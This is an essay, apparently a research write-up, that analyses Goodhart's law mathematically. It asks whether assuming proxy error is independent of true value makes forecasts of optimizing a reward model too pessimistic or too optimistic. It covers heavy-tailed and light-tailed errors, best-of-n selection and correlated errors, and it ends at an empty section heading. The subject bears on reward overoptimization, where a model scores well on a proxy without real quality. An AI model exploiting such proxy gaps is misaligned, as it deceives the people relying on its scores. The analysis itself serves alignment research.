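# Is independent proxy error a pessimistic or an optimistic assumption about Goodhart's law?

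## The proxy model and the question

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original claim that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the version most people know in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace this history and note that mathematical versions of the law are only a few years old.

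Goodhart's law applies wherever a number stands in for something harder to measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of committees that count citations because nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of failure. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores lie in a region where the familiar relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks that relation. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the metric for their own ends. Theorems that assume independent error formalize the regressional case.

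Let V be the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is, and let U be the proxy score, the number that someone optimizes. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

Suppose a reviewer scores plans. A plan that deserves a 5 (its true value, V) and gets an 8 (its score, U) has an error of +3, and a plan that deserves a 6 and gets a 4 has an error of −2. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, use this example with an AI system drafting the plans and people rating them. In other work, V may appear as utility, gold reward or the goal G, and U as the metric M.

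The equation alone assumes very little, because X is just U minus V, which exists whenever the two are on the same scale. (Thomas and Kwa grant that X may be an unnatural quantity to single out, since only pairs of true values and scores are given.) The substantive assumptions are about how often X is extremely large and whether it depends on V. Several theorems assume that X is statistically independent of V and derive what happens to V when U becomes very high. Does assuming independence make the forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic?

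### Selecting on the proxy

The simplest model of optimization draws outputs from some source, such as a language model, and keeps those whose score U is at least a threshold t. The quantity of interest is the average true value V of the outputs kept, written E[V | U ≥ t], where E means "average" and the bar means "given that". A higher t means stronger optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who permits only those states in which the metric clears a cutoff. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests that the same rule could describe a satisficing agent, one that picks at random among all actions it finds acceptable.

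El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead select the top fraction α of outputs by score, for instance the top 1 percent, and study what happens as α shrinks towards zero. For any one distribution of U, this is equivalent to using a threshold, because each α has its own cutoff.

Practitioners use best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated n answers with a language model, scored them with a reward model (a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer) and kept the one with the highest score. In one test, n was as high as 60,000. Best-of-n acts much like selecting the top-scoring fraction of about 1/n, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the exact relation in *Whether or Where?*. Let the winner's rank u be the share of all possible outputs that score lower than it. Then u has probability density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates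 near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 percent. The formula depends only on ranks, so stretching the scale of the scores has no effect if their order stays the same.

Real training does more than filter a fixed pool. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, tends to find some high-scoring behaviours rather than others. However, Gao and colleagues tried both best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models, and found fairly similar results when they plotted gold reward against proxy score. This gives some justification for studying filtering, the simpler process.

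### Light and heavy tails

Selection at the top depends on how often very large values occur. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with human heights. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts heights with the sizes of cities, earthquakes and personal fortunes, which appear to follow power laws. Power laws are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential. Kwa and colleagues define X as heavy-tailed if e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without bound as x increases, for every positive c.

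The difference shows in how likely an outcome beyond one threshold is to be beyond a slightly higher one. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), fewer than 1 percent of outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean also reach five. For a power law in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x², 64 percent of outcomes beyond 4 are also beyond 5, and 99.5 percent of those beyond 400 are also beyond 401. If a heavy-tailed quantity exceeds a very large value, it almost certainly exceeds that value by more than one unit.

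Heavy-tailed errors occur in practice. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of the uncertainties scientists report for their measurements, finds that disagreements of five standard deviations occur up to 100,000 times as often as one would naively expect. But X can be heavy-tailed even when V is not. For example, a reviewer could occasionally make a very large mistake about plans whose true quality hardly varies.

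### Independence and two weaker conditions

X is independent of V when the distribution of X is the same for every value of V. For the reviewer, this means that a hopeless plan and a superb one are equally likely to get three points too many, and equally likely to get three too few.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang adopt independence "for simplicity", and a look at the algebra shows how much simplicity it buys. A plan of quality v clears the threshold t only if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the share of plans of quality v by the probability of an error that large, and the average true value among the survivors is

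E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X ≥ t − v | V = v) dv ÷ ∫ f(v) P(X ≥ t − v | V = v) dv,

where f is the probability density of V. Under independence the condition "V = v" drops out of both integrals, and a single function, the tail of X, serves for every v. Kwa and colleagues begin their proof for heavy-tailed error from that simpler formula. Without independence one needs a separate error distribution for each level of quality, and knowing the overall distributions of V and X no longer settles the answer.

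Independence is also a plausible assumption for some errors. Features such as a confident tone or a tidy layout may raise a plan's rating without improving its quality. If they are as common in bad plans as in good ones, the error they add to the score is independent of quality. Assuming independence also isolates one mechanism. If selection still disappoints, the cause must be the shapes of the distributions of quality and error, since the reviewer is not misjudging a particular sort of plan. It is unclear how well this describes actual reviewers or reward models, and Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

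People easily confuse independence with weaker conditions such as zero correlation, which rules out only a straight-line trend between V and X. Suppose plans have quality 4, 5 or 6, equally often, and the reviewer overrates the 4s and 6s by one point and underrates the 5s by two. The overrating of the 4s cancels the overrating of the 6s, so the correlation is zero, even though a plan's quality completely determines its error.

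Unbiasedness is stricter than zero correlation. It requires E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v, so overratings and underratings average out at each level of quality. The reviewer who dislikes 5s fails this test. But a reviewer can pass it and still make much larger errors on some plans than on others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. That error is unbiased and light-tailed at every v, but not independent of V. The difference between unbiasedness and independence matters because the outcome of strict selection depends on the chance of a very large overrating, and we can infer little about that chance from an average error of zero.

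Independence does not imply unbiasedness either. A reviewer who adds one point to every score makes an independent error that averages +1. The extra point doesn't change any ranking, so we can subtract it.

### The rule of comparison

Whether independence is a pessimistic assumption depends on what we compare it with. A fair comparison keeps the selected fraction and the marginals (the separate distributions of true value V and error X) the same, changes only how V and X go together, and looks at the average true value of the selected outputs. For example, suppose we have a thousand outputs, each with a true value, and a thousand errors to assign to them. Assigning the errors at random amounts to independence. Giving the largest overratings to the best outputs, or to the worst ones, would change how V and X go together but leave the marginals the same.

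The same threshold on U can keep different fractions of outputs, because the dependence between V and X changes the distribution of U. Let V and X be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, U has variance 2, and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.7 percent of outputs. If their covariance is +0.5, U has variance 3 and the same threshold keeps 4.2 percent. If it is −0.5, U has variance 1 and the threshold keeps 0.13 percent. Comparing the two correlated cases at a threshold of 3 would therefore compare one selection with another about thirty times as strict.

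Some sources hold the threshold fixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi, for example, condition on the metric exceeding a level m and compare different covariances at the same m. That is a legitimate but different question. Where the two rules disagree, the fixed fraction seems the better guide to practice, because someone who can generate a thousand drafts keeps the best one, whatever its score.

The fixed-fraction rule has its own drawback because it does not hold constant the correlation between U and V, which people often use to judge a proxy. In the normal example, that correlation is 0.71 under independence, 0.87 with the positive covariance and 0.50 with the negative one. So two cases that count as comparable under the rule can look like a good proxy and a mediocre one before any selection.

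At a given selected fraction, independence is a pessimistic assumption if it predicts a lower average true value than the actual relation between V and X gives, and an optimistic one if it predicts a higher value. The same assumption can be pessimistic for the top tenth and optimistic for the top millionth.

Two reference points give the predictions a scale. The lower is the base mean E[V], the average true value without selection. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures the gain from optimizing a proxy as the expected gold reward of the chosen response minus this mean. The upper reference point is the average true value from selecting the same fraction directly on V, which no proxy can exceed. As the fraction shrinks, this upper point rises toward the largest value V can take, or without limit if V has no maximum.

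Maximizing a proxy almost inevitably raises the true goal less than maximizing the goal itself would, which the essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* calls a tautology. The claim that true value V declines as selection gets stricter is separate, and it need not hold for every proxy. Even when V falls from a peak, it may still end above the base mean, so selection can still help. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart only for a fall all the way back to the base mean, which is no worse than choosing at random.

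## What happens when error is independent of value

If error is independent of value, selecting on the proxy may fail to help, but it cannot leave the chosen outputs worse on average than outputs picked at random. For every threshold t,

E[V | X + V > t] ≥ E[V].

To see why, consider only the outputs whose error equals some fixed number x. Because X is independent of V, their average value before the cut is E[V]. An output in this group clears the threshold when V > t − x, so the cut removes the outputs with the lowest V, and the average of the rest is at least E[V]. This holds for every x. The average over all survivors is a weighted mean of these group averages, with each x weighted by its number of survivors, so it is also at least E[V].

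Suppose a plan's true value is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, and a coin flip decides whether the reviewer scores it correctly or three points too high. The average true value of all plans is 5. If plans need a score of at least 6 to pass, the correctly scored 6s pass along with all the overrated plans, and the average true value of those that pass is 5.25. If they need at least 7, all the overrated plans pass and no others do, so the average is 5 again. It is 5.5 when the minimum is 8 and 6 when it is 9. As the minimum increases, the average rises, falls and rises again, but it never goes below 5.

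The floor also applies to best-of-n, which is equivalent to drawing a cutoff from a suitable distribution and then picking at random among the outputs above it. The floor holds for every cutoff, so it also holds for the mixture.

The proof uses independence only to treat the outputs with error x as a fair sample. If the plans that get three extra points were mostly 4s, their average would be below 5 before any selection, and the argument would fail. Under independence, selection therefore can't push the average value below the base mean, however extreme the errors. Positive association between V and X is enough to guarantee this floor, so full independence isn't necessary. If the real relation between V and X does push selected outputs below the base mean, independence was an optimistic assumption.

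### Heavy-tailed error

The average can fall all the way back to the floor. Kwa and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5, which has three conditions besides independence. First, V has a finite mean. Second, X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ÷ P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. Two draws give two chances of a single huge error, and a ratio of 2 means that practically every huge total comes about in this way, rather than from two fairly large errors. Power laws and lognormal distributions are subexponential. Third, the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1,

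t^p · P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V].

When a heavy-tailed error exceeds a high value, it almost certainly exceeds a value one point higher too. A plan that is one point better needs an error one point smaller to pass a high proxy threshold, but this gives it almost no advantage.

The proof makes this precise by giving each output of value v a weight

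Q(v) = P(X > t − v) ÷ P(X > t),

which measures how much selection favours it over an output of value 0. If Q were 1 for every v, selection would leave the distribution of V unchanged. Kwa and colleagues split the possible values of V into four regions and show that in each one the departure of Q from 1 ceases to matter as t grows. The borders depend on a function h(t) that goes to infinity, but slowly. As an illustration, take an error with P(X > x) = 1/x², values V scattered around 0, a threshold of 10,000 and h = 100.

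Most outputs have values between −100 and 100. In this range, Q is between 0.98 and 1.02, so selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. As t grows, the range widens to include nearly all outputs, and Q within it gets closer to 1.

Outputs worse than −100 have a Q between 0 and 1, so selection makes them less common. Removing them could raise the average only slightly, because V has a finite mean and they contribute almost nothing to it.

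An output with a value between 100 and 9,900 clears the threshold only if V and X are both unusually large. When error is subexponential, this is much rarer than a single huge error. Its probability shrinks faster than P(X > t)/t, so such outputs contribute nothing in the limit, even though each may have a value of nearly t.

Finally, an output with a value above 9,900 gets through almost entirely because of its value. Each one is worth about 10,000, so a few could raise the average a lot. Their effect is negligible only if they are more than about 10,000 times rarer than huge errors, which is why the third condition requires more than a linear factor.

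The result is very different when the value tail is only a little lighter than the error tail. Let P(V > t) = 1/t^2.5 and P(X > t) = 1/t². At a threshold of 10,000, about one survivor in a hundred owes its score to true value. Those survivors have an average true value of about 16,700, which adds some 165 to the overall average. This contribution roughly triples each time the threshold rises tenfold, so the average true value grows without limit even though nearly every survivor passed because of a large error. If V has the heavier tail by more than a linear factor, the roles of V and X swap, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out. The average error among the survivors then returns to its unconditional mean, and the rest of the score is true value.

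### What "catastrophic" means

In the comments under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart" for a return to the base mean, because ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reader also worried that an AI company might take the result as proof that, at worst, optimization does no harm.

One of the authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a network that completely loses an old skill while it trains on a new one. Such a network performs the old task at about chance level. The author added that they had not studied outcomes below the base mean because independence rules them out, and that earlier work had already formalized how optimizing for one goal can damage another. The author also argued that "catastrophic" is a fair description, because if alignment training leaves a model no more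 aligned than the raw pretrained network, that is bad for the company that trained it, and for a superintelligent system, a random outcome might be a disaster.

That last point depends on what the base mean represents, which differs from case to case. The reader's worry is still a good reason to cite the theorem carefully. "Catastrophic" here means no gain, and harm is ruled out only by the floor, which follows from the independence assumption. So the theorem is no evidence that a real proxy with heavy-tailed errors is harmless.

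### Very light-tailed error

Theorem 6 gives the opposite result. Suppose that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit. Normal error and bounded error satisfy this condition, but error with an exponential tail does not, because the ratio stays constant. The condition also excludes some thin tails that fall in widely spaced jumps, but the same proof works for those if we replace the 1 with a number larger than the spacing. The condition places no restriction on the tail of V. Gao and colleagues had earlier shown a special case, and Kwa and colleagues prove counterparts of both theorems for training that penalizes a model for departing from its starting point.

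The proof is short. Pick any target c, and compare outputs worth less than c with outputs worth more than c + 1. The first kind needs an error above t − c. For the second kind, an error above t − c − 1 is always enough. Write p for P(V > c + 1), which is positive because V has no upper bound. Then, among the survivors,

P(V < c) ÷ P(V > c + 1) ≤ (1/p) · P(X > t − c) ÷ P(X > t − c − 1).

The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. For example, if the error is normal with standard deviation 1, errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as errors above 10, so an option of quality 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10 as an option of quality 0.

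We still need to check that a few very low-value survivors cannot drag the average down. Let q be the average value of all outputs worth less than c. Applying the argument for the floor to these outputs alone shows that the survivors among them still average at least q. If a is the share of survivors worth less than c, and b is the share worth more than c + 1, the overall average is at least c + b − a(c − q). This is more than c once a/b is smaller than 1/(c − q). Since c was arbitrary, the average eventually exceeds any bound.

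Average true value can grow without limit as the score rises, but slowly. If true value V and error X are both normal with mean 0, and X has four times the variance of V, the average true value at a score of u is u/5. Each extra point of score therefore adds, on average, a fifth of a point of true value and four fifths of a point of error.

Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems by simulation. They drew V with a standard deviation of 2 and X, in most cases, with a standard deviation of 1. They then selected the draw with the highest proxy value out of n, for n up to 65,536, and ran 100 trials of each setting. With normal error, the selected draw's true value rose steadily with n. They also tried lognormal error and two versions of Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails. In five of the six combinations with these errors, true value rose at first and began to decline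 between 100 and 1,000 draws. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, the selected draw was never significantly better than an average draw.

Neither theorem covers exponential tails. Take V normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X have a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tails are exponential. When the threshold is high, an output with V one point higher is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to clear it, and this ratio stays the same as the threshold rises. The average true value of the outputs that clear it therefore approaches 1, one standard deviation above the base mean, even though V has no upper bound.

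### Three outcomes for bounded value

Many true values have a maximum. For example, a program can do no better than pass its tests. Gui and colleagues published a theorem in October 2026 that gives the limit of strict selection in all three cases when V is bounded and error is independent of V.

An output with an extreme score s has error s if its value is 0 and error s − 1 if its value is 1. The smaller error is more probable, by a factor that depends on the error distribution. For normal error with standard deviation 1, the ratio of the two densities is e^(s − 1/2), which is about 13,000 at a score of 10 and keeps growing with s. For Laplace error with scale 1, the ratio is e at every score above 1. For Student's t error with 3 degrees of freedom, the ratio is about 1.5 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at 100, and it approaches 1 as the score increases.

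Let λ be the limit of the natural logarithm of this ratio, which may be infinite. Gui and colleagues show that the average true value at the top of the scores tends to

E[V e^(λV)] ÷ E[e^(λV)],

an average that gives each value v the extra weight e^(λv). If λ is infinite, as with normal error, the limit is the largest value V can take. If λ is positive and finite, as with Laplace error, the limit is a plateau somewhere between the base mean and the maximum. If λ is 0, as with power-law and lognormal errors, the weights are equal and the limit is the base mean.

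When V is 0 or 1 with even odds, the ratio gives the odds that an output with an extreme score is a good one. Those odds grow without bound for normal error, which gives a limit of 1. For Laplace error with scale 1 they are e to 1, which gives e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. For heavy-tailed error they approach 1 to 1, which gives 0.5. The approach to these limits can be slow, as the average true value of the selected outputs shows:

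| Selected fraction | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Top millionth | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

At the top 10 percent, Laplace and heavy-tailed error look the same. The heavy-tailed column peaks at about 0.74, when about the top 18 percent is kept, then loses the whole gain as selection tightens. The size of the errors changes the limit only for Laplace error. Reducing the Laplace scale from 1 to 1/2 raises the plateau to 0.88, while halving the other two errors would change how quickly they reach their limits but not the limits.

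These limits partly determine whether independence is a pessimistic assumption. With normal error, independence predicts the best possible outcome under extreme selection, so the assumption is either accurate or optimistic. With heavy-tailed error, it predicts no lasting gain, which is pessimistic if the actual relation between V and X preserves some gain and optimistic if that relation brings the mean of V below its base value.

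Gui and colleagues also show that stricter selection never lowers the average true value, whatever the distribution of V, if the density of the error is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. Normal and Laplace errors both have this property. For any other error in their model, there is a two-valued V whose expected value falls as the score rises over some range.

### Where the decline begins

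El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found the same dependence on the error's tail in a paper dated October 2024. In most of their cases V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error the average true value rises to a plateau. For an error rate of 1 their formula gives 0.58, as does the formula of Gui and colleagues. With power-law error it rises, then drops sharply and returns to the value without optimization. They call this case the strong Goodhart's law and describe further optimization as harmful, because among the top-scoring outputs a higher score goes with a lower true value. The harm is a loss relative to the peak. Even their worst case under independence ends at the base mean, not below it. (Majka and El-Mhamdi sort these results by the tails of V and X before they drop independence.)

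For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate when to stop optimizing. Over-optimization can set in once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of V. Under independence, this ratio equals √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value. At a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49 percent can already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the threshold is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These estimates are rough and apply only to power-law errors, but they show that even a high correlation may not make strong selection safe.

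In the analysis of Gui and colleagues, the tail of the error determines whether true value eventually declines, and the correlation only changes the n at which the decline becomes visible. They simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with a bounded V and six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom the tail is still technically heavy, and the theorem still predicts a return to the base mean, but the return is so slow that true value was still rising at n = 512.

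Rare errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose V is 0 or 1 with even odds and the error is normal, except that one output in a million gets its error from a power law instead. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that the rare errors change the average true value by at most 0.001 for any n up to 1,000. But as n keeps growing, the average true value approaches 1 without the rare errors and 0.5 with them.

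## Error that rises or falls with value

A reviewer who gets carried away by good plans gives them more undeserved points than weak ones, so the error rises with true value. A more cautious reviewer avoids very high and very low marks, overrating weak plans and underrating strong ones, so the error falls with true value. When error is independent of value, selected outputs are on average no worse than random ones. That guarantee still holds for the first reviewer, but whether it holds for the cautious one depends on how steeply the error falls.

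### Positive association

There are several ways to make "X tends to rise with V" precise. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a Boeing research report, start from the usual requirement that Cov(V, X) is not negative. A stricter one is that Cov(f(V), g(X)) is not negative for any non-decreasing functions f and g. Their own definition, positive association, is stricter still, because it lets each function depend on both variables:

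Cov[F(V, X), G(V, X)] ≥ 0

for all F and G that never decrease when V or X increases. Independent variables satisfy this, and so do variables that lie on a non-decreasing curve. Esary and colleagues describe these as two extremes of association.

The floor follows directly. True value V is a non-decreasing function of the pair (V, X). So is the function that equals 1 when V + X > t and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is therefore not negative, which means that

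E[V; U > t] − E[V] · P(U > t) ≥ 0,

where the first term is the average of V with every rejected output counted as zero. Dividing by P(U > t) gives E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V]. The journal version, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), proves in general that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are themselves associated. So V and U are associated too, and the floor holds for any selection rule that never gives a higher score a smaller chance.

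A non-negative covariance between V and X does not guarantee that selecting on the proxy raises average value. Suppose plans have quality 4, 5 or 6, equally often. The reviewer scores the 5s and 6s correctly but flips a coin for each 4, adding or subtracting three points. Errors average zero at every level of quality, so the covariance is zero. But only the overrated 4s score 7, so a cutoff of 7 selects plans worth 4 when the average plan is worth 5. This can't happen when V and X are jointly normal. Pitt (1982), in *Positively Correlated Normal Variables are Associated*, proved that jointly normal variables are associated exactly when their correlations are non-negative.

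The floor holds under a weaker condition than positive association. It is enough that, for every x, the outputs with an error of at least x have an average value of at least μ, the base mean. To see why, compare the real rule, which keeps outputs with V + X ≥ t, with an imaginary rule that keeps outputs with X ≥ t − μ. The real rule is looser than the imaginary one for outputs with V > μ and stricter for outputs with V < μ, so switching to it can only add above-average outputs and remove below-average ones. The imaginary rule's selection averages at least μ by assumption, so the real rule's does too.

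Selection can therefore do worse than chance only if the outputs overrated by more than some amount are worse than average. In the coin-flip example, all the overrated plans are 4s.

Positive association guarantees the floor, but the outcome can still be worse than with independent error. Suppose a reviewer scores 90 plans, 30 each of quality 4, 5 and 6, giving 30 of them an extra 1.5 points and scoring the rest correctly. If the extra points are independent of quality, ten plans of each quality get them. The 30 highest scores then go to the ten overrated 6s, the ten overrated 5s and ten of the correctly scored 6s, whose true quality averages 5.67.

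Now suppose the reviewer gives the extra points to twenty of the 5s, ten of the 6s and none of the 4s. The top 30 are then ten 6s and twenty 5s, with an average of 5.33. The additional overrated 5s take the places of correctly scored 6s.

Error and value are positively associated in this second case. *Relationships Among Some Concepts of Bivariate Dependence* (Esary and Proschan, 1972) gives a criterion by which, among outputs of value at most v, the share with an error of at most x must never rise as v increases. Here the share of plans without extra points is 100 percent among the 4s, two thirds among the 4s and 5s together, and two thirds among all plans. So independence can be an optimistic assumption even about a reviewer who favours better plans, although the outcome stays above the base mean of 5.

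### Error that is an increasing function of value

At the other extreme of association, the error is a function of value that never decreases as value rises. The proxy U = V + X then increases whenever V does, so it ranks outputs exactly as true value would. Selecting the top fraction by score therefore selects the top fraction by value, which is the best possible outcome however heavy the error's tail is.

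For example, let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be X = e^V, which has a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. The top millionth of outputs by score has an average true value of 4.95. If V and X keep the same distributions but are independent, that average is about 0.04, and the heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that it goes to zero as selection gets stricter.

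In the aligned case, every output in the top millionth is overrated by more than 100 points, but these are still the best outputs available. The size of the overrating is therefore a poor measure of the harm. A reward model that exaggerates real differences in quality would make very large scoring errors and still choose the right answer every time.

### Two formulas for normal value and error

Real errors usually lie between these extremes, and we can calculate the results exactly for the whole range if V and X are jointly normal. Suppose they have mean 0, variances a and b, and covariance c, which must lie between −√(ab) and √(ab). The score U = V + X then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c.

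The best straight-line prediction of V from U is βU, where

β = (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

The remainder V − βU is uncorrelated with U. For jointly normal variables, it is therefore also independent of U, so selecting on U leaves the remainder's average at zero. The average true value of any group selected by score is then β times the group's average score.

The outcome of selection now depends on how we fix its strength. If we keep outputs that score at least m, and m is high, the average score of the survivors is only a little above m, because normal tails are so thin. Their average true value is then about

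m(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi study this version. If instead we keep a fixed fraction of outputs, the survivors' average score is a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number i. The standard deviation of U is √(a + b + 2c), so the average true value is exactly

i(a + c) ÷ √(a + b + 2c).

Animal breeders call i the selection intensity. Groen Kennisnet's table *From selected proportion to selection intensity* gives i as 1.755 when breeders select the top 10 percent of animals, 2.665 for the top 1 percent and 3.960 for the top 0.01 percent.

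The results below cover one case in which errors vary more than value and one in which they vary less:

| Variance of V (a) | Variance of X (b) | Covariance (c) | Average V at a score of 6 | Share of outputs scoring at least 6 | Average V of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.2% | 2.01 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.36% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.027% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −1.50 | 0.001% | −0.94 |
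| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.29 | 1.2% | 5.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.36% | 4.77 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 6.00 | 0.027% | 4.62 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 12.00 | one in a billion | 5.33 |

For comparison, selecting the top 1 percent directly on V would give 2.67 when a = 1 and 5.33 when a = 4.

### Why the formulas can disagree

When errors vary more than value (a = 1, b = 4), a positive covariance raises average value by both measures and a negative one lowers it. When errors vary less than value (a = 4, b = 1), a covariance of +1 lowers the average value at a score of 6 from 4.80 to 4.29 but raises the average value of the top 1 percent from 4.77 to 5.04.

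Differentiating the formulas with respect to c shows where this comes from. At a fixed threshold the derivative is

m(b − a) ÷ (a + b + 2c)²,

so its sign depends only on whether b is larger than a. At a fixed fraction the derivative is

i(b + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)^(3/2),

which is positive whenever c is greater than −b, and therefore for every positive covariance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from their normal case that a positive covariance makes the outcome worse for the goal. That is correct only at a fixed threshold, and only if a is greater than b. If the variances are equal, the covariance has no effect at a fixed threshold. For example, if V and X both have variance 1, a score of 3 corresponds to an average value of 1.5 whether the covariance is 0.5, 0 or −0.5. But the average value of the top 1 percent by score falls from 2.31 to 1.88 to 1.33 as the covariance falls from 0.5 to 0 to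 −0.5.

The threshold formula gives a different answer because covariance changes the scale of the scores. If a = 4 and b = 1, the covariance c can range from −2 to 2. At c = 2, the error is always half the value, so U = 1.5V and a score of 6 means the output is worth 4. At c = −2, the error is always minus half the value, so U = 0.5V and a score of 6 means the output is worth 12. Both proxies rank every output perfectly, and the second looks three times as good at a score of 6 only because that score is much rarer under it.

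So if error and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, independence is a pessimistic assumption at every selected fraction.

### When falling error does harm

The average error of outputs of value v is (c/a)v, which falls as v rises if c is negative. Each additional point of quality changes the expected score by 1 + c/a points. If c = −a, the reviewer's error cancels, on average, each point that a better plan earns, so the score carries no information about quality and selecting on it is the same as choosing at random. If c is below −a, better plans get lower scores on average, and selecting on the score is worse than choosing at random.

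Because c cannot be below −√(ab), harm requires b to be greater than a, meaning that errors vary more than true value does. The correlation between V and X must also be below −√(a/b), which is −0.5 when a = 1 and b = 4. If c = −1.5 in that case, the correlation is −0.75 and the top 1 percent has an average true value of −0.94, below the base mean of 0.

Stricter selection increases the harm without limit. In this example, the top millionth has an average true value of −1.75, compared with +2.21 under independence. The distributions of value and error are the same in both cases, and both have light tails. The theorem that true value grows without limit when error is very light-tailed therefore depends heavily on independence. Assuming independence is so optimistic here that it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

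If errors vary less than value, no covariance can bring the average below the base mean. At a fixed fraction, the average true value falls as c falls to −b, where it reaches its minimum of i√(a − b), and then rises again. It exceeds its value under independence once c is below −2ab/(a + b). With a = 4 and b = 1, the minimum is the 4.62 in the table, the threshold is c = −1.6, and the average reaches 5.33, the best possible result, at c = −2. So even a strongly negative covariance can make independence a pessimistic assumption.

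In the worst case, c = −b, users can nevertheless take scores at face value. There β = 1, so an output that scores 6 is worth 6 on average. A careful rater who always reports a best estimate of quality would produce errors like this, because such a rater's estimates are cautious and so overrate the worst outputs and underrate the best.

Honest estimates are the least useful for selection in this comparison because it holds the variance of the error fixed. A rater with independent errors of variance 1, scoring plans whose quality has variance 4, could turn the scores into honest estimates by multiplying each one by 0.8. The ranking would not change, so the same plans would be selected. But the variance of the error would fall to 0.8, and the error's covariance with quality would go from 0 to −0.8. An honest rater whose errors still have variance 1 must therefore know less about the plans.

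A negative covariance is thus not a sign of a bad proxy, since rescaling the scores is enough to create one. The ranking matters more. When c is greater than −a, a normal proxy with dependent error ranks outputs just like a proxy whose error is independent and has variance

a(ab − c²) ÷ (a + c)².

This follows from writing U as (1 + c/a)V plus a part that is independent of V, and then dividing by 1 + c/a. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = 1, the equivalent variance is 0.75 instead of 4. For a = 4, b = 1 and c = −2, it is zero.

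This equivalence lets us apply results about independent normal error to dependent normal error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for instance, proved that with independent normal error, the correlation between score and value within the selected group goes to zero as the selected fraction α shrinks, but only about as fast as 1/√(ln(1/α)). They call this a very weak Goodhart's law. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the correlation is 0.45 among all outputs and about 0.15 within the top 1 percent. The score is much less useful for comparing the selected outputs with each other, although their average value still rises as selection gets stricter. The same holds for dependent normal error whenever c is greater than −a and the proxy isn't already perfect.

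### Falling error in practice

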